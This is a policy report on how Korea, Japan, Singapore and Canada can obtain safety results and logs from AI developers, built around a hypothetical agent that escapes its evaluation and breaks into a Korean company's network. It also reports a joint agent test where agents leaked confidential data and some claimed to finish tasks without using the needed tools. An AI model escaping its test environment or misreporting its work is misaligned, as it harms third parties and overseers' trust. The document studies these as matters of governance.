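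There is less public evidence of agreements with developers in Canada and Singapore. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's website lists research with industry, joint tests with foreign counterparts and a memorandum with Australia's industry department, but no agreement with a developer. One may still exist, and the federal government did deal directly with OpenAI in 2026. Singapore AISI likewise mentions partnerships in general terms without naming a developer. However, Google and several Singaporean agencies tested AI agents on public-sector tasks for four months in a controlled environment that the government opened in August 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks*. A government that is considering buying a product can use the prospective sale to get the developer to cooperate, even without a safety institute.

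### Who decides what gets tested and published

With a downloaded model or a customer account, the institute chooses the tests and the timing, but it can test the model only after release. Under an agreement, it has to negotiate the tests and timing with the developer. Kakao and the institute will review the results together and discuss how much to disclose, so the company has a say in what the public learns.

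Korea's general policy gives companies a similar say over what is published. Until 2026 the institute published very little. In May 2026 it released a list of the 42 models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026, with their names and the categories of test but no scores. It had already published results for only one of them, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, in December 2025, as the country's first safety evaluation. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, told 이나연 in June 2026 that the institute would now publish as much as possible unless the company refused, and might hide a model's name on request.

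Under this policy, a company with a good result has good reason to consent, while one with a bad result can refuse or ask for anonymity. The published evaluations are therefore likely to look better than the full set. People in the industry told 이나연 that the institute had probably also hesitated to publish because scores would reveal the gap between foreign models and government-funded Korean ones.

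In response to criticism, the ministry told Money Today that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It said that Japan, Singapore and Canada had published none and that Britain had published only two, both joint projects with the United States. The British count seems inconsistent with the same article, which describes a British report on an OpenAI model that the testers received before its release. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network, work that would take a specialist about 20 hours. The ministry's count for the other countries may therefore also be unreliable.

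### Testing agents together

All four institutes took part in the international network's third joint exercise, whose reports came out in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Australia, the European Commission, France, Kenya and Britain as the other participants. The exercise tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the other, on cyberattacks. Not every participant ran every test. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents well and did not set out to rank models.

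Singapore and Korea then ran a narrower test of their own, which gives a better idea of what an institute can discover without special access. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leak confidential data while doing ordinary office work for a user with no bad intentions. The 12 tasks included onboarding a new employee, searching the web, and work in customer support, software operations and personal productivity.

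The testers looked for five kinds of failure. An agent might fail to recognise sensitive information, such as a password, or might send internal information to an outside audience. It might also break a stated policy, collect more data than the task required or exceed its intended access. Both institutes used the same scenarios but built their test environments separately, and each had a language model grade the runs against criteria written for the task. They also studied the method itself, because automated and human graders can disagree about what counts as a leak.

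None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. The institutes recorded 660 runs, according to TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, a second-hand summary. On average, the best agent met about 85 per cent of the correctness criteria and 84 per cent of the safety criteria, but only 40 per cent of its runs were fully correct and fully safe. None of the weakest agent's runs met that standard. The averages are higher because one leaked record is enough to fail a run, even if the agent does everything else properly. Some agents leaked data despite explicit instructions on how to handle it, and some reported finishing a job without having used the necessary tools.

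Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) announced the end of the exercise in January, and Korea's institute released the detailed report in June. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent for its personnel department can learn what may go wrong but not which product to avoid.

Testers can run this kind of test through a customer account, because they invent the office and its secrets themselves and can record everything the agent does there. The logs in the test case are much harder to get, because they cover what an agent did inside a real company and the developer holds them.

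### What the institutes test at home

Of the four institutes, Korea's has the most testing of individual models on the public record. In October, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, described a visit by ETNews reporters to the institute's site in Seongnam, south of Seoul, where staff demonstrated a platform for evaluating models. The institute tests recent Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and national security, and examines what agents do when they act on their own. The reporters also visited Selectstar, a private company that tests the AI services businesses use, looking for weak points in each. The two kinds of testing complement each other because a model's abilities don't determine how well a service that uses it is protected.

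Kim told 김 in November that fixed questions are no longer enough to test agents. In a cyberattack test, for example, a model once only had to solve separate security puzzles. Now the institute has to watch it find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target inside a simulated network. Testers must repeat these long runs many times, which raises the cost. The same model can also score differently in Korean and English. Kim has asked the government for an isolated facility that Korean companies could share, and wants private firms to take over specialised tests. The facility would also reduce the risk of an agent escaping into someone else's systems during evaluation, as happens at the start of the test case.

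The Japan AI Safety Institute says that around ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to improve its free testing tool, and that more than 30 organisations take part in trials on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. In January 2026 it also published a framework for responding to AI incidents. By helping companies test their own systems, the institute reaches many more of them than a small team of testers could, but the companies keep the results.

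Singapore's institute does much of its work through competitions. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises the institute's 2026 red-teaming challenge, in which people from 14 countries looked for data leaks in English and regional languages and found weaker protection in some languages than in others. The Canadian institute mainly publishes guidance, including advice from July 2026 on what evaluators should disclose about their tests.

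### The restricted models of 2026

In 2026 access became most valuable for models that developers restricted to selected users. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to selected companies and institutions under a programme called Project Glasswing. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom reportedly took part. The American export controls in June cut off the Korean participants for a time, according to 민나리. In October Anthropic reorganised its access for security specialists into three levels and continued to examine each applicant before deciding which level to grant.

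Korea's government approached Anthropic about Mythos in May. Officials from the science and foreign ministries, the intelligence service, the financial regulator and the safety institute met the company's head of global policy. They asked Anthropic to share information before it disclosed vulnerabilities, according to Digital Today's *Govt asks Anthropic to share info ahead of vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The request was not legally binding.

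No published account shows Korea's institute testing Mythos, and in November Kim still described access to unreleased models as an unsolved problem. Private companies in Korea got to use Mythos on the developer's terms, while the institute had no assured access. If the letter that Britain's institute published is accurate, none of the four institutes had access to Mythos 5.1 in November. It is unclear whether the institutes in Japan, Canada or Singapore obtained an earlier version.

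### Does voluntary access suffice?

When Korea's institute opened in 2024, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The case for voluntary access depends on that distinction. A developer that lets outsiders test an unfinished model is inviting them to find faults. If the testers could fine the developer, its lawyers would want to check every document first, and its engineers would probably say less. If the institute cannot punish it, the developer risks little and gains expert testing in a language its own staff may know poorly. Kim also wants other countries to recognise Korean results, which would save companies from repeating similar tests in each market.

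The 2026 agreements give this argument some support. An institute with six technical evaluators secured cooperation from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Kakao within about six months, directly or through its ministry. But its lack of powers can't explain how much access it got. Britain's institute has no more power but far more testers, and it has tested models before release. In the United States, five large developers take part in voluntary tests before release, and in August the White House discussed a testing period of up to 30 days. American developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington that don't apply to Seoul or Ottawa.

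Critics of voluntary access argue that it fails when a developer has something to hide. A developer can submit the models it expects to do well and withhold the one that worries its own engineers. It also has less reason to cooperate after an incident. A favourable test before launch helps sell the product, but after a break-in the company's logs may become evidence in a lawsuit or a criminal case. Concern for its reputation can still lead a developer to come forward, as OpenAI's late but voluntary approach to the Australian authorities suggests, but a government with no power to demand the records has to accept the developer's timing.

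Evidence from the four countries cannot settle this part of the argument. Developers can refuse privately, so outsiders don't know how often they have turned the institutes down, or why. The Korean record does show that voluntary access gave the institute plenty of released models to test but, up to August 2026, no unreleased ones. The Kakao agreement may change that for Korean models. Access to foreign models is harder to secure, since the clearest interruptions in 2026 came from the US government. A Korean statute requiring access could not have lifted a US export control, and would have left Anthropic with contradictory orders from two governments.

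The memoranda also do not help much in the test case, because none of their reported terms requires a developer to hand over safety results or logs after an incident. The closest is Korea's arrangement with Anthropic to exchange information about cyber threats quickly, but its reported terms do not let Korea demand a particular document.

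## What can Korea's science ministry demand of developers?

The AI Basic Act gives Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT the powers that the country's safety institute lacks. The ministry can collect safety results, demand documents, send officials into a company's offices, order the company to end a breach and fine it. But the safety duties it would enforce with these powers apply only above a very high compute threshold, and in January 2026 the ministry said that no model anywhere met the conditions. The highest fine is 30 million won, or $20,418 at the exchange rate in TRT World's *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models* (2026). The ministry has also promised that, in principle, it will not investigate or fine companies until at least January 2027.

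### Which law applies, and to whom

The Act has changed twice since the National Assembly passed it, most recently on 20 January 2026. The provisions that matter most to a developer of advanced AI keep their original numbers in the Ministry of Science and ICT's current version: Article 32 on safety, Article 36 on domestic representatives, Article 40 on fact-finding investigations and Article 43 on administrative fines. An enforcement decree sets out the details. The president signed it on 21 January 2026 as Presidential Decree No. 36053, and it took effect with the Act the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

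The January 2026 amendment mostly promoted the industry. Some of it applied at once, and the rest had to wait until 21 July for a revised decree, as the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) explained. The government approved that decree on 14 July. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists what it covers: priority for AI products in public procurement, help for groups who struggle to use AI, venture funding for startups, and rules for AI research institutes. None of these provisions changes developers' safety obligations to the ministry.

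Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that Choi Woo-seok, head of the ministry's AI safety and trust division, told companies at a January meeting that they would still be subject to the law if they moved overseas but kept serving Korean customers. Covering conduct abroad matters because the most advanced models come from the United States and China.

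The same article exempts AI that exists solely for defence or national security, within limits that the decree sets. The science ministry has no powers under the Act over purely military systems, however much computation went into training them. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that the army also uses.

### The duty to manage risks and hand over the results

Article 32 requires the operator of an AI system above the threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also have a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'*, the government introduced these duties to address the danger of very advanced AI slipping out of control and seriously harming society.

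The second paragraph of the article, as enacted, requires the operator to submit the results of this work to the minister. The third directs the minister to issue a public notice on how operators should carry out the duties and submit their results. A developer above the threshold must therefore submit its safety results to the ministry even if there has been no incident or suspicion of wrongdoing.

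The duty is still narrower than a licensing requirement. Article 32 does not require the minister to approve a model before release, and it gives no power to ban one merely because its test results look alarming. If a developer identified a danger, took reasonable steps against it and reported all this properly, the ministry would have little ground for objection. The article itself also sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

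It can also be hard to tell which duties fall on which company. The Act divides "AI business operators" into those that develop AI and those that use someone else's AI in their own products and services. CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, complained that the law and the draft decree used the general term "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted the decree to separate a developer's duties from those of a company that puts the system into a service. The distinction matters for Article 32 because a Korean company that adapts a very large foreign model can hardly assess risks in training runs it never saw, while the foreign developer may know nothing about how the Korean company uses the model.

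The results go to the minister under Article 32, and the safety institute plays only a supporting role. The ministry could ask the institute's evaluators to read a developer's submission and assess the quality of the tests, which would be sensible because they know more about testing than most officials.

### How much computation is 10^26 FLOP?

The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a processor performs, counted over the whole of a system's training. A system that reaches this threshold falls under Article 32 only if it also meets two conditions listed by DLA Piper: it uses cutting-edge technology, and its risks could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

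In March 2026, ZDNet Korea quoted the ministry's illustration of the threshold, which a developer would reach only by running tens of thousands of graphics processors for several months. In practice, no Korean company was subject to the rule.

The illustration holds up for Nvidia's H100, a processor that many developers have used for training. It can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Real training runs get perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of processor time. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is roughly 95,000 GPU-months, where one GPU-month is one processor running for a month.

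A developer with 30,000 such processors would therefore need a little over three months. One with 1,000 would need about eight years, which explains why the ministry does not expect Korean companies to cross the line soon. Newer processors do the same work faster, perhaps in fewer than half as many GPU-months, and the ministry wants to spend trillions of won on them in 2027, so a Korean model could eventually cross the line.

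Kim Kyung-man, the head of the ministry's AI policy office, said at a briefing on 20 January 2026 that no AI at home or abroad currently met the standard, according to ZDNet Korea. The claim is harder to accept for foreign AI than for Korean AI. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, and the American company xAI was already running a cluster of that size in 2024. At least one foreign developer had probably passed that number by January 2026.

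Kim may have meant that no model met all three conditions together, since he also said that officials would judge technology and other factors alongside computation. That distinction was missing from some press reports. SBS, for example, described the standard as 10^26 operations plus an overall judgement of design goals and risk, then reported that practically no model at home or abroad had reached it. If the ministry relied on the other two conditions, it decided that the most advanced models in the world either did not use cutting-edge technology or did not pose a serious enough risk. It would be odd to say that they did not use cutting-edge technology. The claim about risk is at least arguable, but it became harder to defend during 2026 as agents broke into real organisations' systems.

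Computation is also hard to measure. Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish how much they used, so the ministry may have to estimate it or ask. Jeong Ju-yeon of Startup Alliance, a Korean startup support organisation, argued at the January meeting that cumulative computation is almost impossible to measure for a whole system, and that the decree should apply the threshold to individual models instead. It isn't obvious whose computation counts when a product combines several models, one of which may have been trained on another's outputs.

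### A representative in Korea

Article 36 requires large foreign operators with no office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry. The rule applies to operators that meet any one of three thresholds: global annual revenue of 1 trillion won, Korean revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The largest American developers easily meet the first.

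As the Assembly enacted it, Article 36 makes the representative responsible for submitting the safety results that Article 32 requires, applying to the ministry for a ruling on whether a system counts as high-impact AI, and helping carry out the duties that follow if it does. High-impact AI is the Act's term for systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, hiring and transport. If the representative breaks the Act while doing these tasks, the law treats the breach as the developer's own.

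This gives officials an address in Korea and someone who must answer letters about the results, but the logs and engineers may still be abroad. The representative's listed tasks also don't include responding to an investigation, so a representative might pass on a demand for documents and leave the developer to decide whether to answer.

### How an investigation starts and where it can go

The ministry's strongest powers are in Article 40, a late addition to the bill. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause*, the ministry added the article at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, and lawmakers dealt with it in a single day.

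The minister may open a fact-finding investigation after discovering or suspecting a breach, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. The breach has to concern one of a few duties:

- labelling AI-generated content, including deepfakes (Article 31, second and third paragraphs);
- managing the risks of a system above the compute threshold and submitting the results (Article 32, first and second paragraphs);
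- protecting people affected by high-impact AI (Article 34, first paragraph).

A serious incident is a trigger only if it gives the ministry reason to suspect that an operator broke one of these duties. Suspicion is a low bar, though. If a developer had a duty to manage risks, an incident in which its agent broke into a company's network would be decent evidence that its risk management had failed.

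Once the investigation is open, the ministry can require the operator to hand over relevant material. If it needs more, its officials may enter the operator's offices or other business premises and examine books, documents and other material or objects. The procedure follows Korea's general statute on administrative investigations, under which officials ordinarily give seven days' written notice. They may skip the notice if it would let the operator destroy evidence. If the investigation confirms a breach, the minister can order the operator to stop or correct it.

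Companies particularly disliked the idea that a complaint could trigger an investigation. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* called the clause one of the most controversial in the Act and reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a startup. The government responded in April 2025 that it might add exceptions through the decree. A competitor could file a malicious complaint, and a ten-person company can't easily spare anyone to answer it. But this fear is mostly about missing labels on generated content, since a company that small won't train a model with 95,000 GPU-months of computation.

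The Act also has a softer instrument. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, may send AI companies recommendations or opinions on ethics and the proper use of AI, ZDNet Korea reported in January. Public agencies that receive one must submit an improvement plan within three months. The report mentions no such deadline for companies, so for them a recommendation is a form of administrative guidance.

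### What the ministry can fine, and when

Article 43 caps administrative fines at 30 million won. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a service relies on AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. The ministry can therefore fine a company for either of the first two without first issuing an order. For any other breach, it must investigate, confirm the breach and issue an order, and it can fine the company only if the company disobeys.

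| What the operator fails to do | Where the duty stands | When the ministry can fine |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a service relies on generative or high-impact AI | Article 31, first paragraph | At once |
| Appoint a domestic representative | Article 36 | At once |
| Label generated content | Article 31, second and third paragraphs | After the operator ignores an order |
| Manage the risks of a system above the threshold | Article 32, first paragraph | After the operator ignores an order |
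| Submit safety results | Article 32, second paragraph | After the operator ignores an order |
| Meet the duties for high-impact AI | Article 34, first paragraph | After the operator ignores an order |
| Hand over documents or admit officials during an investigation | Article 40 | Article 43 names no fine for this |

The last row is the weakest point in enforcement, because a developer that refuses a demand for documents breaks the law but Article 43 sets no fine for the refusal. Kim Hyung-jun runs the AI law centre at the National Information Society Agency, a public body that works on digital policy. He told the January meeting that the Act contains no criminal punishment either, and that people had exaggerated the legal risk to companies. He meant to reassure startups, but this is just as reassuring to a large developer that does not want to hand over its documents.

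The ministry would have to prove the breach some other way. That is easy if the developer failed to submit safety results, because officials know what they have received. It is much harder if the question is whether the developer assessed its risks properly, because the evidence is in the documents the developer is withholding.

The maximum fine of 30 million won is also small relative to large developers' revenue. A company that only just meets the 1 trillion won revenue test in Article 36 earns that much in about 16 minutes. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and at that rate the company earns the same amount in about half a minute. The ministry could presumably issue a new order and fine a developer again if it still did not comply, but it would have to do so very often for the fines to become a significant cost.

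### The grace period

The suspension began as a concession to startups. In October 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the National Assembly that he was considering a grace period for the investigation power, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. Hwang Jeong-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker, wanted three years without investigations or fines for ventures and startups. In November the ministry promised a grace period of at least one year, but its announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned only fines.

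By January 2026 the ministry had extended the promise to investigations. Choi said at the meeting on 6 January that it would defer both for at least a year and focus on advice, and the briefing two weeks later confirmed this. The earliest end date is 22 January 2027, but "at least" allows the ministry to extend the period.

At the briefing the ministry said that it would not use these powers "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. The grace period is only a policy on how the ministry uses its powers, and Article 40 has been in force since January 2026. Nothing in that article would stop the minister from opening an investigation if a foreign agent shut down a Korean hospital. However, any investigation in 2026 would have departed from the policy, and the ministry had signalled to companies that they should not expect one.

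The duties still apply even though the government has suspended the sanctions, as Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, stressed in an August 2026 iNews24 column. He was writing about companies' duty to check before launch whether a system qualifies as high-impact AI, and he advised them to keep records proving they had checked. The same reasoning applies to Article 32. A developer that meets all the conditions already owes the ministry its results, and the ministry could ask in 2027 why it had not received them.

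### Too weak, too vague or too strict?

Critics who find the Act too weak and those who find it too strict often object to the same clauses. Choi Kyoungjin, a Gachon University professor who leads the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation, citing the definition of high-impact AI as his main example. ITIF also criticised broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers".

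The ministry has tried to reassure companies by reading the definition narrowly. Kim Kyung-man said that a system counts as high-impact only if it does seriously risky work in one of the listed areas with no human involved. The ministry's example was a self-driving car at level 4 or above, which drives itself without a person ready to take over. On this reading, a system used for job applications or loans is not high-impact if a human makes the final decision.

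Lee Keun-woo's advice to companies is more cautious. He argues that if a recruiter simply copies an AI system's ranking, a human name on the approval form will hardly show that the system was unimportant. His is the more sensible argument, and a future minister or a court might agree with him. A company that had relied on the ministry's informal reading would then have a problem, which is why vague duties bother companies even when nobody enforces them.

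In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for 19 changes to the Act. One complaint was that AI that companies use only internally faces the same rules as AI services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo (2026).

Other critics think the Act does too little for people affected by AI. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the Act gives those people no rights, and that Korea should ban some uses of AI, as the European Union does. The newspaper also reported doubts about whether Korea could regulate foreign systems, citing xAI's chatbot Grok, which had caused an outcry over deepfakes of children.

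The ministry responds that it designed the Act mainly to promote the industry. Kim Kyung-man said over 80 per cent of the provisions do that, and described the safety duty as a device for future, far more powerful AI. SBS quoted him as conceding that the Act was not perfect and saying that the ministry would work on amendments while applying it. In March, when a forum at the Assembly discussed additions to the Act, Choi Woo-seok gave a more general reason for caution. ZDNet Korea reported him as saying that regulation is hard to undo once a government has made it.

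That is a fair argument against writing detailed rules for products that will look different in two years, but it is weaker against Article 32. A duty to hand over existing safety results would add little work for a large developer, which runs most of these tests anyway, and would give Korea's government information it cannot get now. Without such a duty, officials discover that they lack the power only after an incident, when the developer's lawyers have already told staff not to talk.

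### The repairs of 2026

The ministry began to revise the Act two months after it took effect. A study group met for the first time on 25 March 2026, and according to ZDNet Korea the ministry gave it five examples of changes that would need new legislation:

- a separate definition of deployers, the companies that put someone else's AI into use;
- a deepfake rule that covers only depictions of people;
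- a safety test that looks at a system's actual danger instead of cumulative computation;
- a narrower definition of high-impact AI, with a government register of such systems;
- compulsory publication of impact assessments for AI in the public sector.

The change to the safety test would matter most to developers of advanced models. With a threshold such as 10^26 operations, a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will be covered. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A test based on danger would depend on what a model can do, and the ministry would need evidence of this that is mostly held by the developer. Unless the new rule let officials demand test results to decide whether a model is covered, a developer could avoid the rule by withholding them.

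The study group planned to draft its proposals by June, reconcile them in the third quarter, and bring them to the National AI Strategy Committee in the fourth. An industry source who asked not to be named told ZDNet Korea that clarification was welcome but reopening such a young law showed how unstable it was.

Without waiting for the group, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, iNews24). Some would relax the labelling rules, for instance for pictures in which AI only corrected the colours. Another would extend the definition of high-impact AI to systems that assign work and manage employees.

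Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced the most ambitious safety bill on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argued that the Act has general rules on high-impact AI but no proper system for handling dangerous models and the cyber threats they create. Designation would let the government act on a particular model without waiting for it to fit a general definition. Its usefulness would depend on what "manage" means in practice, especially whether the developer of a designated model would have to hand over documents or face a serious penalty.

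A less noticed bill, proposed on 25 June by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 others, fits the test case better. It would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. An agent that left its test environment and entered a Korean company's network would be strong evidence of a breach of this duty. If the Assembly also added the duty to the list in Article 40, the ministry could investigate without first having to measure anyone's computation.

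In early August, two of the nine bills were still open for public comment and the other seven were before the Assembly's science committee. An Assembly official expected more bills to follow.

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation. By then, lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI since the current Assembly opened in 2024, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to OhmyNews (2026). The committee sorted 274 of the 477 into four fields. Only 15 concerned AI safety and trust, while 102 dealt with misuse and 157 with developing AI or spreading it through the economy.

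Under the framework, ministries are to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. But the Act does not cover defence and national security, so the government wants separate legislation there, as Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* explained. In other areas, the government aims for rules that companies can predict, but promises to act immediately if a danger to life, health or basic rights is confirmed and the law has a clear gap. The committee also created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan.

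The framework binds ministries when they draft laws but does not expand what they can demand of a developer. It does make new safety powers more likely to appear as amendments to the Act than as a separate statute. The committee's agenda that day covered the framework, the task forces and a system for sharing government data, so it was not yet considering the study group's five changes. Near the end of the year, the ministry's powers still came from Articles 32, 40 and 43.

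### The test case in Korea

In the test case, a foreign developer's agent has broken into a Korean company's systems during an evaluation, and the developer has declined to share its safety results and logs. The ministry would first have to show that the Act applies. Article 4 covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and the break-in affected a company in Korea. The developer could reply that the company never used its model. Its position would be weaker if it sold other AI services in Korea.

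The next obstacle is that the model has not been released. Shin & Kim (2026) summarise the Act as binding operators when they provide high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, and a developer that is still testing a model is not providing it to anyone. But Article 32 refers to risks throughout a system's life, which surely includes testing, and the Federation of Korean Industries evidently believes that the Act covers AI that a company keeps in-house. The ministry could argue either way. If it accepted the developer's argument that testing is not provision, it would have no case under the AI Basic Act.

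The model would then have to meet the threshold. A new model from a leading developer has quite possibly used more than 10^26 operations, but the ministry would probably have to estimate this from outside. It would also have to conclude that the model is at the cutting edge and that its risk is serious enough, though it said in January that no model in the world qualified. The break-in would help it show that the risk is serious enough.

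If the ministry overcame all these obstacles, the developer would have to give it the safety results under Article 32. If the results were missing, the ministry could open an investigation under Article 40. Officials could then demand the logs, because they would show whether the developer had monitored the agent and responded properly. They could also visit the developer's Seoul office, if it had one, but the staff there would probably work in sales and the logs would probably be on servers in another country.

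If the developer still refuses, Article 43 sets no fine for that refusal, so the ministry would have to rely on the one breach it could prove without help, the failure to submit safety results. It could order the developer to submit them, and fine it up to 30 million won if it ignored the order. To impose the fine before 22 January 2027, the ministry would also have to make an exception to its own grace period. Half a minute's revenue would cover the fine, and the developer could still withhold the logs after paying it.

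The ministry has other powers over hacking under the Network Act, Korea's law on online services. These mostly concern the company that was attacked. Officials could use them to obtain that company's records and reconstruct what the agent did on its network, but they would not learn what the developer had known about the model beforehand.

The police may have a better chance of getting the developer's logs. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in Korea whatever the size of the model, although prosecutors might struggle to prove intent if an AI agent did it unprompted. A judge can issue a warrant for evidence held in Korea, but for servers abroad the police would need the developer's cooperation or a request to its home government, which can take months.

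If the agent took personal data, the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, could open its own case, provided it could treat the developer as responsible for handling the data. In 2022 the commission fined Google 69.2 billion won, more than 2,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. But the commission would investigate the personal data and the police would investigate the intrusion, and neither has a general right to demand every safety test the developer ran before the agent escaped.

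## What can Japan's government do under its 2025 AI promotion law?

Japan's AI law covers almost everyone who develops AI or uses it in business, but it doesn't let the government compel any of them to act. Korea's science ministry, by contrast, has binding powers over a very small number of developers. In Japan, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy for the prime minister, can study a problem, ask a company questions and give it advice. If the company ignores the questions or advice, officials cannot fine it under the law or order it to comply. To get a document from an unwilling developer, they have to use another statute, usually the one on personal data.

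### A law written to promote AI

The Diet passed the law on 28 May 2025. Part of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to a Cabinet Office summary from November 2025. In that summary, the Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the law, that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people are anxious about AI.

The law, which the government translates into English as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), defines AI broadly enough to cover a shop's chatbot as well as the most advanced models. Article 3, which comes closest to addressing safety, states that misused AI can help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency in how people develop and use AI. The Act contains no compute threshold and no duty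 to test models or report incidents.

### What the articles ask of a developer

Under Article 7, anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in business, "must cooperate" with the government's AI measures. Universities and other research bodies have a weaker duty under Article 6, which only requires them to "endeavor" to cooperate. A foreign laboratory that has released nothing might claim to be a research body, but the claim would be weak if it planned to sell its model.

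The Act doesn't specify what a company must do to fulfil its duty to cooperate. It doesn't list documents that companies must provide or set a deadline, and it gives no official the power to do so. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether cooperating with a policy of promoting AI includes handing over unpublished test results.

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes all cabinet ministers, adopted them on 19 December 2025. The communications and economy ministries also have more detailed guidelines for businesses, which they last updated in March 2026. The Act has no penalties, but the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) warns companies not to ignore the subject, because these guidelines set the standards of conduct in practice. A Japanese court might well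 consult them when deciding whether a developer was negligent, though a company does not break the law merely by departing from them.

Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which AI misuse has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It then gives companies and others guidance, advice or information based on what it learns. Unlike Korea's ministry, the Cabinet Office doesn't need to suspect a breach before starting this work. But Article 16 gives it no power to demand information or enter premises, so it learns only what companies tell it and what it can find for itself.

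The first paragraph of Article 25 lets the Headquarters request materials from ministries, local governments, incorporated administrative agencies and certain other public corporations. These bodies include IPA, the agency that houses Japan's safety institute. The Headquarters could therefore ask IPA for what the institute knows about a developer's model, and a careful developer would want its access agreement to cover such requests. The second paragraph lets the Headquarters ask anyone else, including private companies, for cooperation if it finds this "particularly necessary".

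| Provision | Whom it addresses | What the government can do | If a developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 7** | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Call on them to cooperate with its measures | No penalty |
| **Article 13** | The government | Issue guidelines | No penalty |
| **Article 16** | The government | Study cases, then give guidance, advice or information | No penalty |
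| **Article 25, first paragraph** | Public bodies, including IPA | Request documents and explanations | Does not cover private developers |
| **Article 25, second paragraph** | Anyone else | Ask for cooperation | No penalty |

The Act has no chapter on penalties and ends with the rules on the Headquarters and some supplementary provisions. According to One Asia Lawyers, only one of its articles really addresses companies.

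### Why a company may decline administrative guidance

Guidance and advice under Article 16 are forms of administrative guidance, which Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 regulates. In administrative guidance, officials request, recommend or advise that a particular person do something or stop doing it, without using a power to order it.

Officials must stay within their agency's responsibilities and remember that guidance works only through the recipient's voluntary cooperation. They may not treat anyone unfavourably for declining. They must tell the recipient what they want, why, and who is responsible for the request, and put this in writing if the recipient asks.

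Before the 1993 Act banned retaliation, officials had used or threatened it against companies that did not follow their guidance. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal refused the trade ministry's request to cut steel production, and the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal. Courts had already begun to set limits. The city of Musashino, in western Tokyo, refused to supply water to a builder who had not followed its guidance on blocks of flats, and in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the mayor's criminal conviction for the refusal.

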